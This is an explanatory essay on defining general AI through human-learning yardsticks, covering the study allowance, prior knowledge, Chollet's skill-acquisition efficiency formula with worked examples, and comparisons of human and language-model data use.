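# Human-learning yardsticks for general AI: exams, new skills and the measurement of learning ability

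## What a human-learning yardstick is and where the idea comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the broad range of intellectual abilities that people have, as opposed to a program that does one thing well. Researchers have never agreed on how to recognise such a machine. Some would judge it by what it can do, and others by what it can learn to do. The second group describes the learning in human terms, such as passing a professional exam after a course of study, picking up a programming language in days, or mastering an unfamiliar game in minutes. A human-learning yardstick is a test or definition of this second kind. It combines a skill, a limit on study or practice, and a group of human learners for the machine to match.

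Compare two specifications that differ only in the limit on study:

- The system passes the bar exam.
- The system passes the bar exam after a few months of study.

The bar exam is the licensing test for lawyers in the United States. Any route to a passing score satisfies the shorter specification. A team of lawyers could spend ten years writing rules into the system, or a company could train it on every past exam. The longer specification rules out most of those routes because it requires the system to start out unable to pass and limits what may happen between then and the exam. A system that meets it has learned a skill from a limited amount of study, which is a much stronger reason than a passing score alone to expect that it could do the same in another field, such as veterinary medicine.

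A few months is a sensible allowance for someone who has already been through school and law school, but it leaves out most of the preparation. A month is also not an obvious unit for a machine that can take in a textbook in seconds and doesn't sleep. The allowance could mean twelve weeks on the calendar or the amount of reading a human candidate gets through in twelve weeks.

### The three parts

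The skill is whatever the learner must be able to do at the end, together with a way of measuring it. An exam score is only a proxy for that ability. It is a fairly good proxy for people, since someone who can answer a long exam on contracts and property law can usually do much that the exam left out. That inference is less reliable for machines. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in a chapter for the OECD that test designers built human exams to distinguish between people or to judge whether a person is fit for something, and that the same exams can mislead when a machine takes them.

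The study allowance is the material, time, attempts and practice that the learner may use between first meeting the task and taking the test. It is the part authors most often leave vague. For example, "after a course of study" might include a teacher who answers questions or a hundred marked practice papers, either of which makes the task easier.

A comparison with humans has to specify which humans. "Human level" on the bar exam could mean the average candidate's score, the minimum passing score, or the score of a typical adult, who would fail. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions. Without one, saying that a machine learns "as fast as a person" is a guess. The conditions matter as much as the group, so people who have an hour and no reference books are a poor comparison for a machine with a search engine.

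### What counts as study for a machine

Many of the systems that researchers now measure against these yardsticks are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code by predicting what comes next. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Pretraining is the first and largest-scale round of learning. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and after each batch of predictions a training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right continuation slightly more likely. Later rounds include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

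A model can also use material that was not in its training data. If a user pastes a new statute into the input, the model can answer questions about it. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. The model can use the statute only while it stays in the input, so a new session starts without it unless the surrounding software has saved notes.

Three months of studying law doesn't correspond neatly to either process. The student's knowledge builds up day by day and is still there the following year. Researchers call the machine equivalent continual learning, meaning learning that accumulates and lasts after a system goes into use. Anyone who wants to apply "a few months of study" to a language model therefore has to decide what that means. It could mean putting a textbook in the input, updating the model's weights on the textbook, or doing both and adding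 a file of notes. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

It is also unclear whether pretraining is itself a kind of study. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel raised two popular analogies with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In one, pretraining is like the first 13 to 18 years of life, when children do little work but come to understand the world. In the other, it is like the billions of years of evolution that shaped the brain. Sutskever saw some resemblance to both but accepted neither. He said that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining and knows far less, yet somehow knows it more deeply.

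The answer to that question determines what counts as prior knowledge, meaning everything a learner brings to the task from evolution, schooling or earlier training. A related but narrower worry is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Contamination makes a score suspect on any exam, because the model may be recalling the answers. If the training data contains forty textbooks on the subject but no leaked questions, the model has prepared fairly under a specification that only requires it to pass the bar exam. The textbooks become a serious problem when the specification also limits study, because the model did most of its studying before the measured study period began.

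### From the child machine to the robot student

The idea of schooling a machine is about as old as the field. Turing (1950) is famous for the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a typed conversation. The game tests finished performance, regardless of how the machine acquired it. In the last part of the paper, Turing asked how anybody might build such a machine, and he began by estimating the labour involved. He said he would be surprised if the program needed more than a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so some sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be thrown away.

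Turing wanted a quicker way to program a machine to imitate an adult mind. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience, and that a programmer need only supply the initial state. He hoped that a child's brain held "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", in which case a program for it might be short and a teacher could do the rest. As a first approximation, he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

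That assumption is the earliest version of the study allowance among these texts, although Turing meant it as a forecast of how much work would be needed and didn't use it to set a pass mark. He instead proposed comparing child machines with each other. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again, using judgement in place of natural selection. Turing had tried some of this himself, with signals for reward and punishment, but said his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also pointed out that each "yes" or "no" gives the pupil at most one bit of information, so a machine needs some other channel, such as language, to learn at a tolerable speed.

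In his 1988 presidential address to what is now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the speech recognition pioneer Raj Reddy set the field a list of challenges for the next thirty years. According to *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* (Mani, 2021), one was for a machine to read a first-year physics textbook and answer questions on its chapters. Another was to assemble an appliance after watching a mechanic do it. Reddy kept the reading problem on a shorter list that he published later, "Three Open Problems in AI", where the task is to read a chapter and answer the questions at the end of it. Each task clearly limits what the machine may learn from to one book, one chapter or one demonstration.

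When the thirty years were up, the people assessing progress mostly overlooked it. AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, part of the 2021 report of a long-running study based at Stanford, counted the textbook reader among the challenges that the field had fully or significantly solved. A footnote weakens this to "partially solved", because GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could answer many questions reasonably well after training on many textbooks and other online material. Mani was more cautious and saw moderate progress. His main example was Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI that scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions without diagrams from the New York Regents science exam for eighth-graders. He noted that earlier attempts had avoided reading altogether, because people had encoded the text and the questions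 by hand.

These results measure the skill itself. GPT-3 had already been trained on a large collection of text, so its scores do not show what it learned from any single book. Reddy's machine, by contrast, reads a book and can then answer questions that it could not answer before.

The most careful early specification came out of a one-day workshop in Redmond in June 2005. It appears in MITRE's *Selected Grand Challenges in Cognitive Science* (2005), which the non-profit research organisation MITRE prepared for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Under the name "Scholastic Grand Challenge", Lynette Hirschman and Lisa Ferro described a course that several competing systems would take together, one chapter at a time:

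1. Each system studies the chapter for a fixed period.
2. The systems put questions to a human teacher in a virtual classroom, in ordinary language, and all of them hear every question and every answer.
3. Each system works a set of problems. The teacher grades them, and a system below the cut-off goes no further.
4. A second session with the teacher follows, on what went wrong, and then the next chapter begins.

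Some of the remaining rules seem designed to prevent cheating. They limited the time systems could spend with the teacher, partly so that no system could extract a ready-made knowledge base one question at a time. The systems also lost their network connection once the course began, so that they could not search the web for matching questions and answers or ask a human in a chat room. Later tests could cover earlier chapters, which makes this one of the few early proposals with any check on retention. The targets rose in stages, starting in the first year with a primer written for the purpose, *A Young Computer's First Reader*. By year five the winner would score 65% in a course for ten-year-olds, and by year ten it would read a college textbook and reach at least 85% of human performance on a standardised test.

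The same MITRE volume also includes an exam challenge, in which a system must take the SAT, the American college admission test, and score at the 50th percentile of that year's high-school candidates. The challenge specifies a skill and an exact human comparison, but it doesn't limit how much the system may learn beforehand.

Two rules of the Scholastic challenge now conflict. Entrants were to have no prior knowledge of the subject, but they could download whatever they liked before the course. These rules were compatible in 2005 because nobody told the entrants the subject in advance, and a program could store much of the web without learning much from it. According to another proposal in the volume, machines understood essentially none of the text on the web. A language model pretrained on the web follows the download rule but has prior knowledge of nearly any college subject, so keeping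 the subject secret no longer ensures that it is new to the entrant.

Nils Nilsson, another of the field's early leaders, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in his 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", which Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes at length. AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress. His sample list included paralegal, computer programmer, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He anticipated colleagues' complaint that this was far too hard, and replied that humans do all of those things.

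The employment test measures finished performance, but Nilsson's advice on how to reach it was about learning. He argued that researchers should build "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn, or be taught, any of the thousands of jobs people hold, rather than automate the jobs one by one with special-purpose programs. In lecture slides three years later, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) listed this approach as "educating" simple, child-like programs, with Turing's child programme as the first example. However, a company that built a thousand unrelated programs for a thousand jobs would score well on the employment test without having built anything educable.

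*What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested making the employment test concrete with a vocational exam for each job. Probably no single person could pass a long list of these exams. The essay answered that many unusually able people might pass nearly all of them if they could spend a whole lifetime training for each. This answer depends on training time, which the employment test had left out.

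The same essay describes the robot college student, a test suggested in 2012 by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel will say that somebody has created an AGI when a robot can enrol in a human university, take classes in the same way as humans do, and get its degree. The university already supplies what the test needs, since the degree requirements define the skills, the taught course is the allowance, and the other students are the comparison. The condition "in the same way as humans" is important because a robot that already knew the whole syllabus could get the degree without learning anything.

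Goertzel also co-wrote the most systematic attempt to turn human development into a set of milestones. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues, 2012) presents ideas from a 2009 workshop in Tennessee. Its chart has the psychologist Jean Piaget's developmental stages along one side, from an infant's grasping and crawling to an adolescent's reasoning about hypotheticals. Along the other side is the theory of Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children manage with the help of teachers and of inherited tools such as books. Seven scenarios are placed on the chart, including a preschool for robots, the grade-school reading curriculum, and a virtual pupil in a real high-school class. Adams and colleagues did not insist that machines acquire abilities in the order children do.

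Two of the scenarios come close to complete yardsticks. In the video-game scenario, the system gets only the picture, the sound, the controls and the score, and it plays games that its developers did not know about beforehand. The measure includes both how long the system takes to learn and how far it gets. The other scenario is a coffee test, inspired by Steve Wozniak of Apple, who doubted that any robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. For the human comparison, Adams and colleagues thought that a ten-year-old who spent a week watching and practising in a variety of homes could then make coffee in the vast majority of houses. They based this estimate on common sense and did not test any children.

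They acknowledged that a developer could meet any such list with what they called a "big switch statement", a bundle of separate specialised programs and a selector that chooses between them. To guard against this, they proposed drawing each test from a broad class (any textbook, say, rather than one the developers know in advance) and including tasks that are themselves about learning, so that even the bundled programs would have to learn a good deal. They also required that a new task should not need new programming. IBM's Watson, which had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, failed this requirement because moving it into healthcare would take substantial reprogramming, which they likened to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of work.

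### Learning to do every job and already doing it

Two more recent definitions centre on the capacity to learn. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks begun by the researcher François Chollet in 2019, defines AGI in its *ARC-AGI Series* as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans." Efficiency here means roughly how much new skill a learner gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses, which Chollet calls skill-acquisition efficiency. The definition focuses on efficiency because developers who can build in unlimited knowledge, or collect unlimited training examples, can "buy" a high level of skill on any given task, and the score then mostly reflects the money and data they put in.

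In the interview with Patel, Sutskever gives an illustration more than a definition. He describes a superintelligent 15-year-old, a great and very eager student who doesn't know very much and is sent off to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. An AI system of this kind would also go through a period of trial and error on the job. Sutskever thinks the term AGI, combined with the success of pretraining, led people to aim for the wrong thing, a system that can do everything from the start. Humans have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they rely on continual learning to acquire it.

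Patel contrasted a finished mind that knows how to do every job in the economy, an idea he attributed to OpenAI's charter, with a mind that can learn to do every job. Sutskever agreed that he meant the learner. The charter, from 2018, sets a slightly lower bar than Patel's paraphrase, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It still defines AGI by finished performance and doesn't mention how the systems came by their abilities. OpenAI published a newer statement, *Our principles*, in April 2026, and heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), interpreted it as a shift of emphasis away from AGI and towards present-day questions of power.

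The two kinds of definition can classify the same machine differently. A system that outperformed people at most of today's work but couldn't learn anything new would count as AGI under the charter, though not under ARC Prize's definition. Sutskever's student would fail the charter's test on its first day at work because it couldn't yet do any job.

There is a decent case for the charter's approach. An employer who needs the accounts done has no reason to care whether the system learned bookkeeping from one manual or from a million ledgers. ARC Prize itself accepts that automating most valuable work is a useful goal, and objects only to treating it as a measure of intelligence. Slow learning is also less of a drawback in a machine than in a person, because every human accountant has to train from scratch, while a company can train one model at enormous expense and then copy it. Patel added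 that copies doing different jobs might pool what each had learned, which people can't do.

But work changes, and much of what makes an employee useful is local knowledge that no training set contains. Patel guessed that a new hire at Sutskever's company becomes a net benefit after about six months. A definition based on learning accounts for those six months, unlike one based on finished performance, but it is much harder to apply because someone has to find out what the system knew on the first day. Sutskever also gave no numbers for how long the 15-year-old may take to become a doctor or how many mistakes are acceptable on the way.

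Sutskever explained why he thinks a high score can mislead by comparing two students of competitive programming, in which people solve algorithm puzzles against the clock. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said in November 2025 that models are like the first student but more extreme, because their developers gather every competition problem ever set and then generate more. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours that made them enough. Sutskever answered that some people just have "it", and that he had known one such person when he was an undergraduate.

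## Being skilled and being quick to learn

Sutskever's two programming students both did well, one after 10,000 hours of practice and the other after about 100. Comparing them requires looking at both skill and learning efficiency. Skill is the level a learner has reached on a task, such as a contest rating or an exam mark. Learning efficiency is how much skill the learner gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience used. An exam mark measures skill but doesn't show how efficiently the learner acquired it.

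A system can be highly skilled and still be a very inefficient learner. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but it could only play a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters. A strong human player can do well with an unfamiliar character on the first try. Within days of OpenAI Five being opened to the public, players well below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

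People can also learn quickly without being skilled. The quickest learner in a law class would fail the bar exam if they took it in the second week, and some people learn a game quickly but stop improving at a modest level.

In people, skill and learning ability go together often enough that the difference rarely matters. Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess. Anyone who plays it well must therefore have learned it, presumably using abilities that would also help with other tasks. A chess program can play equally well without any of those abilities.

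### What knowledge and data can buy

ARC Prize's complaint that developers can "buy" skill goes back to Chollet's paper. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. A test of skill sets a fixed task that the developers know in advance.
2. Developers can raise a system's score by building in knowledge about the task, and with unlimited knowledge they can reach any level.
3. They can also raise the score by adding training examples, and with unlimited examples they can again reach any level.
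4. Neither method has to make the system better at anything else.
5. Intelligence is the ability to handle tasks that neither the system nor its developers prepared for, so a high score on the fixed task does not show it.

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, illustrates the second step. Its designers had learned how to build a chess player, but neither the program nor that knowledge carried over to anything except similar board games. For the third step, Chollet describes a lookup table that stores a huge number of game situations with a good move for each. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar stored one and plays its move. If the developers can generate unlimited situations, as they can for a video game, they can make the table play as well as they want by adding entries, but it will still handle new situations by copying the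 nearest match.

The third step has a practical limit, because many tasks don't have unlimited examples. Chollet himself cites a driving system for which 30 million training situations were not enough.

Extra data can improve general ability, though it doesn't have to, so the fourth step is easy to overstate. In 2019 Chollet thought deep learning models were much like the lookup table, but allowed that later methods might generalise better. Training on enormous amounts of text has since made language models capable of some in-context learning. The argument still holds because it requires only that a high score could have come from preparation, and nobody can rule that out from the score alone.

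The fifth step depends on a definition of intelligence, and Chollet doesn't present his as the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) reports that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, when Gurevich asked him about it, wondered what real-world phenomenon the model is supposed to correspond to. That question matters less for a human-learning yardstick, because someone who wants to know whether a system could pass a veterinary exam after a few months of study needs to know how well it learns, whatever that ability is called.

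### The formula

Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) restate Chollet's definition without mathematics in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*. If two agents learn a new task to the same level, the one that needed less experience, knowledge or built-in structure is more intelligent.

Chollet's formula turns this into a number. The system trains on a task and then produces a fixed program for it, which has to cope with fresh situations without any further learning. Without the subscripts that only identify the system and the task, the formula is:

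$$I=\underset{T\in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

- $I$ is the system's intelligence over a **scope**, the set of tasks on which the comparison takes place. $T$ is one of those tasks, and Avg is the average over all of them.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- $\omega_T$ is the value of solving it. This is a subjective choice, and a measure of human-like intelligence would give a high value to tasks that matter to people and none to the rest.
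- $C$ is a curriculum, the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training, and $p_C$ is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system up to $\theta_T$, so a system that gets there half the time loses about half its score.
- $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, $P$ is priors (the paper's word for prior knowledge) and $E$ is experience.

The last three come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Let $S$ be the shortest program that reaches the required skill. $H(S)$ is the amount of information in $S$, and $H(S\mid X)$ is the amount that $X$ does not already provide.

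$$P=\frac{H(S)-H(S\mid \text{start})}{H(S)}$$

$$GD=\frac{H(S\mid \text{start},R)}{H(S)}$$

$$E=\frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t\left[H(S\mid \text{state}_t)-H(S\mid \text{state}_t,\text{data}_t)\right]$$

Priors are the share of the solution that the system already has when training starts. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a system that knows a lot about cooking is penalized very little for it on a chess task.

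Generalisation difficulty ($GD$) is the share of the solution that is missing both from the system at the start and from $R$, the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. In Chollet's example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A learner that had stored the two points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. $GD$ measures how much the short rule has to change to work in the test.

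Experience is the total new and relevant information available to the learner across all training steps. Noise doesn't count towards it, and repeated information counts again only if the learner didn't take everything in the first time.

### Three systems with the same mark

Suppose the task is an exam with a pass mark of 80%, so $\theta_T$ is 0.8, and set $\omega_T$ to 1. The shortest program that passes is 1,000 bits long. Three systems take a course, and each is certain to score exactly 80%.

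The quick learner starts with 100 of the 1,000 bits. It learns another 300 from one pass through the course, and the remaining 600 are the generalisation difficulty. The slow learner starts with the same 100 bits and takes the same course, but it needs five passes and learns nothing until the last one, so its experience is five times 300 bits. The well-read system already has 900 bits and takes a short refresher that offers 50 more, which leaves a difficulty of 50.

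| System | Exam mark | P | E | GD | 0.8 × GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 80% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Slow learner | 80% | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Well-read system | 80% | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The quick learner is four times as efficient as the slow one, although they get the same exam score. The well-read system comes last by a factor of almost 30, even though it studied least and would rank first if we counted only study. Most of that factor comes from the numerator, because hardly anything on the exam was new to the system.

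### The two students again

Sutskever's first student practised for 10,000 hours and the second for 100. The second was 100 times as efficient only if both ended up equally good, but Sutskever described only the first as one of the best. To compare learners fairly, Chollet proposes fixing a level of skill that both can reach and comparing what each needed to get there. The first student may also have reached the second's level in 100 hours, then spent the other 9,900 on the last and hardest improvements.

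Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives a related example of two students. Student A learns quickly but slows down at 90% of the material, while student B starts slowly but is faster from that point on. Which student is more efficient depends on where the comparison stops. Chen therefore objects to any definition of intelligence as learning efficiency, which he thinks presupposes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula doesn't presuppose this, since it sets a threshold for each task, but the objection does apply to anyone who quotes a single efficiency figure without the threshold.

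Sutskever said that what the second student had before the 100 hours was the "it" factor, but this term doesn't explain the difference. The student might have had years of mathematics and ordinary programming, and so had already done much of the learning, which belongs under $P$. Or they might have had a better way of learning. For Chollet, a fair test has to control for knowledge of the world, but assumptions about how to learn are part of the intelligence being measured. He concedes in a footnote that the line between them is blurry, because knowledge itself makes learning easier. Observing the student for a hundred hours wouldn't show which explanation was right. It would help to give them a task far from mathematics and programming and see whether they still learned quickly.

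The example shows that students with very different histories can get the same contest result, and that their histories change what one should expect of them next. It proves fairly little about the students themselves. Patel and Sutskever both had the intuition that the second student would have the better career, which is plausible, but neither offered any data for it.

Sutskever's evidence for applying it to language models was that, in November 2025, they did very well on hard evaluations but could still get stuck on simple things. For example, a model might fix one bug but introduce a second, then bring back the first when told about the second. He suspected that companies, without quite meaning to, design their reinforcement learning exercises with the evaluations in mind, though he made clear that this was partly hearsay. Patel suggested that pretraining might already give the model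 the 10,000 hours of practice, because the practice material is somewhere in the data. Sutskever didn't accept that analogy.

### Nobody can compute the formula

$H$ is uncomputable: no program can calculate it for every input. Gurevich adds that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of it. He also shows that generalisation difficulty depends heavily on the programming language used to measure program length. If the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, the difficulty is 1/100. In a language where every such length is a million bits greater, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1. Agreeing on one language in advance would remove the dependence on language, but $H$ would still be uncomputable.

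One reply is to build a stand-in that a computer can calculate, such as the g-index in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021). The system receives a task in English and writes a small program as a diagram of connected steps. Its skill is the diagram's similarity to a reference solution, and generalisation difficulty depends on the distance from that reference to the nearest solution in the training set. Experience is the logarithm of the computation used in training.

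They tried the index on four language models of the GPT-2 era, after further training on 640 to 10,240 examples. The test tasks were very close to the training tasks, with an average distance of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. More seriously, they set priors to the same constant for every model, although their own definition of priors includes previously learned weights and all four models had already been pretrained. The index is computable partly because it leaves out differences in priors, which are the hardest quantity to measure and matter most for a language model.

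Despite his mathematical criticism, Gurevich thinks the formalism works as inspiration and that Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on it. Chollet's practical advice is much simpler than the formula. He recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, listing the knowledge a test assumes, keeping tasks secret from developers, and limiting practice to roughly what a person would get. His grid puzzles, the first ARC benchmark, follow this advice by giving about three worked examples per task.

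He admitted that the puzzles don't quantify generalisation difficulty and that nobody had established whether success on them predicts anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) expands on the second point, arguing that definitions of this kind risk measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. I think this is the more damaging objection, because a rough measure of learning can still be useful, but a test that applies only to coloured grids wouldn't measure general learning, however precise it was.

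### When skill is enough

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds the opposite fault in definitions based on performance, warning that they can be loose enough for existing systems to pass trivially. That wouldn't matter to the employer who only needs the accounts done. Chen worries that a focus on efficiency could even slow work on the accurate models that people want now. He also points out that children learn better than adults, so a definition based on efficiency would imply that human intelligence declines with age.

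Chollet grants much of this. He considers skill a good measure when people only want the system to do the task exactly as specified, but insufficient when the system has to handle situations its developers didn't plan for. Chen's point about children is a good reason not to equate intelligence with efficiency, but it doesn't make efficiency less useful for predicting how someone will cope with a new subject.

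A stronger version of the objection is that if a machine already knows nearly everything, it seldom needs to learn, so its low efficiency score matters little. Because the exam gave such a machine little to learn, the score isn't evidence that it learns badly. A tester would have to find tasks that are new to the machine before drawing any conclusion about how well it learns. How much those tasks matter depends on how much valuable work needs local knowledge or answers that nobody has found yet.

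### Examples, hours or dollars

Suppose a person learns a game in 20 rounds, which take ten hours and cost 300 dollars at 30 dollars an hour. Suppose a machine reaches the same level in 10,000 rounds, which take one hour and cost 5 dollars. The person is 500 times as efficient in rounds, but the machine is ten times as efficient in hours and 60 times as efficient in money.

Chollet's formula counts information, which is closest to counting rounds. He lists computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives that may suit particular uses. A yardstick such as "after a few months of study" measures learning by time, which is probably the unit that favours machines most.

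Experiments on language models show this change in ranking. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, compared two kinds of model on the same 100 million fragments of text. Autoregressive models predict the next fragment from left to right, and diffusion models fill in fragments hidden at random. After one pass through the text, the autoregressive model was well ahead, with a loss (prediction error) of 7.07 against 10.65. With hundreds of passes allowed, the best diffusion model reached 3.55 and the best autoregressive model 3.71. The diffusion models were therefore more efficient when text was scarce but less efficient when computation was.

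The cause is in dispute. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the advantage mainly to randomly dropping fragments during training, and reports that autoregressive models can match it with similar techniques. The ranking may therefore depend more on the training method than on the kind of model. However, Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried masking fragments in autoregressive training and saw no improvement.

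Computation can also substitute for data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) held the training text fixed at 200 million fragments and put no limit on computing power. They used larger models, applied much stronger safeguards against memorising the text, and averaged the outputs of several separately trained models. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. Chollet's buying problem applies here too, because a developer with enough computing power can make a system learn from fewer examples. A formula that counts only information would give full credit for this gain.

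Money puts people and machines on one scale. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement on a problem. In July 2026 it tested this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to cut the time needed to train a small language model. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or 2,400 dollars. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made significant improvements. Across all the models, the horizons ranged from zero to about 3,000 dollars.

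The better agents achieved more for the money than people did at budgets below the horizon, while people achieved more above it. The speedrun measures research output rather than study, and prior knowledge is again a problem because OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't disclosed whether they train their models on NanoGPT. METR expects that the two curves will eventually stop crossing because agents will achieve more for the money at every budget.

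## What the learner already knows before the test

Chollet's formula separates prior knowledge from experience at the point where training starts. The experimenter chooses that point, which causes little trouble when two programs receive the same training. But if a person and a language model study the same textbook, the person starts with twenty-odd years of life and a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while the model starts with its pretraining. Whether the model looks like a fast or a slow learner depends on how much of each history the comparison includes.

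### Three ways of counting

People who argue about this tend to count in one of three ways:

- Pretraining is the model's schooling, and only study for the task counts. Nobody adds primary school to the hours that a candidate spends on the bar exam.
- Pretraining is practice for the task, and all of it counts. Patel's remark about the 10,000 hours of programming practice counts this way.
- Evolution is the human's pretraining, and it counts too. A model's weights start out as random numbers, while a newborn's brain already has working connections to its eyes and muscles.

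The usual example is a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever, speaking to Patel, credited the example to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and accepted the figure. Ten hours is probably low, since California requires learners under 18 to practise for 50, but a fivefold difference matters little here.

Suppose a company pretrains a driving system on a million hours of ordinary video, and the system then needs five hours at the wheel to match a sixteen-year-old driver. The sixteen-year-old has been awake for only about 80,000 hours.

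| What counts | Teenager | Driving system | Who needed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice at the wheel | 10 hours | 5 hours | The system, by a factor of 2 |
| Everything since birth, or since pretraining began | 80,010 hours | 1,000,005 hours | The teenager, by a factor of about 12 |
| All of that plus evolution | 80,010 hours and hundreds of millions of years | 1,000,005 hours | The system, by a huge factor |

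The winner changes from row to row. Comparing the system's million hours with the teenager's ten gives a ratio of 100,000 to one, but that counts the system's earlier experience and leaves out the teenager's, which may include many hours in the passenger seat.

The last row is the hardest to take literally, because the teenager inherited a genome rather than living through evolution. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, which would fit in less than a gigabyte. Sutskever described this inheritance as a small amount of the most useful information possible. Evolution adds far less to the teenager's total when measured by the information it passed on than when measured in years. If the ancestors' time counts, the decades of research behind the system's design should count as well.

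What the learner inherits still matters. Sutskever remembered being excited about cars at five, and thinks he could already recognise them well enough to drive, even though a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. He also pointed out that teenagers can immediately sense how badly they are driving. They can therefore correct themselves without a teacher grading each attempt, whereas developers usually have to arrange such feedback for a machine.

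In *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Patel that pretraining falls between human evolution and human learning, and that in-context learning falls between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He called the amount of data that models need a puzzle but guessed that it doesn't matter much in practice, because a trained model learns very well from a million tokens of input. A token is a word or part of one, and a million tokens is about 750,000 English words, roughly as many as a small child hears in four weeks.

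Patel asked why, in that case, companies build so many special exercises to teach models to use products such as Slack. Amodei answered that the exercises provide variety and that Anthropic isn't trying to cover every skill. He had seen the same thing in the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of fiction and GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web, and GPT-2 began to generalise.

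An employer can reasonably count only the study for the task, but judging whether a machine's method of learning is as good as a brain's requires counting its earlier learning too. A yardstick such as "after a few months of study" also has to count only study for the task, which is fair only if the earlier learning was general. Learning to drive in ten hours would be unimpressive for a teenager who had raced go-karts since the age of six, and a language model has usually had similar preparation in any subject with textbooks.

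### A child's share of words

Language is the one area where researchers have reasonable numbers for both human and AI learners. Children in the United States have heard under 100 million words by the start of adolescence, according to an estimate used in *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives about 50 million words by age five, when children already process syntax much as adults do.

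Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 model, on up to 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. That is more than 100,000 times the adolescent's total. A child who heard ten million words a year would need over a million years to hear that many. Llama 3 is old by now, but Amodei still referred to trillions of tokens in 2026. Wilcox and colleagues note that companies often treat the contents of their training data as a trade secret.

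The word counts leave out some of what each learner gets. A child can see what people are talking about and ask questions. But the child has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound, while a model gets them already separated.

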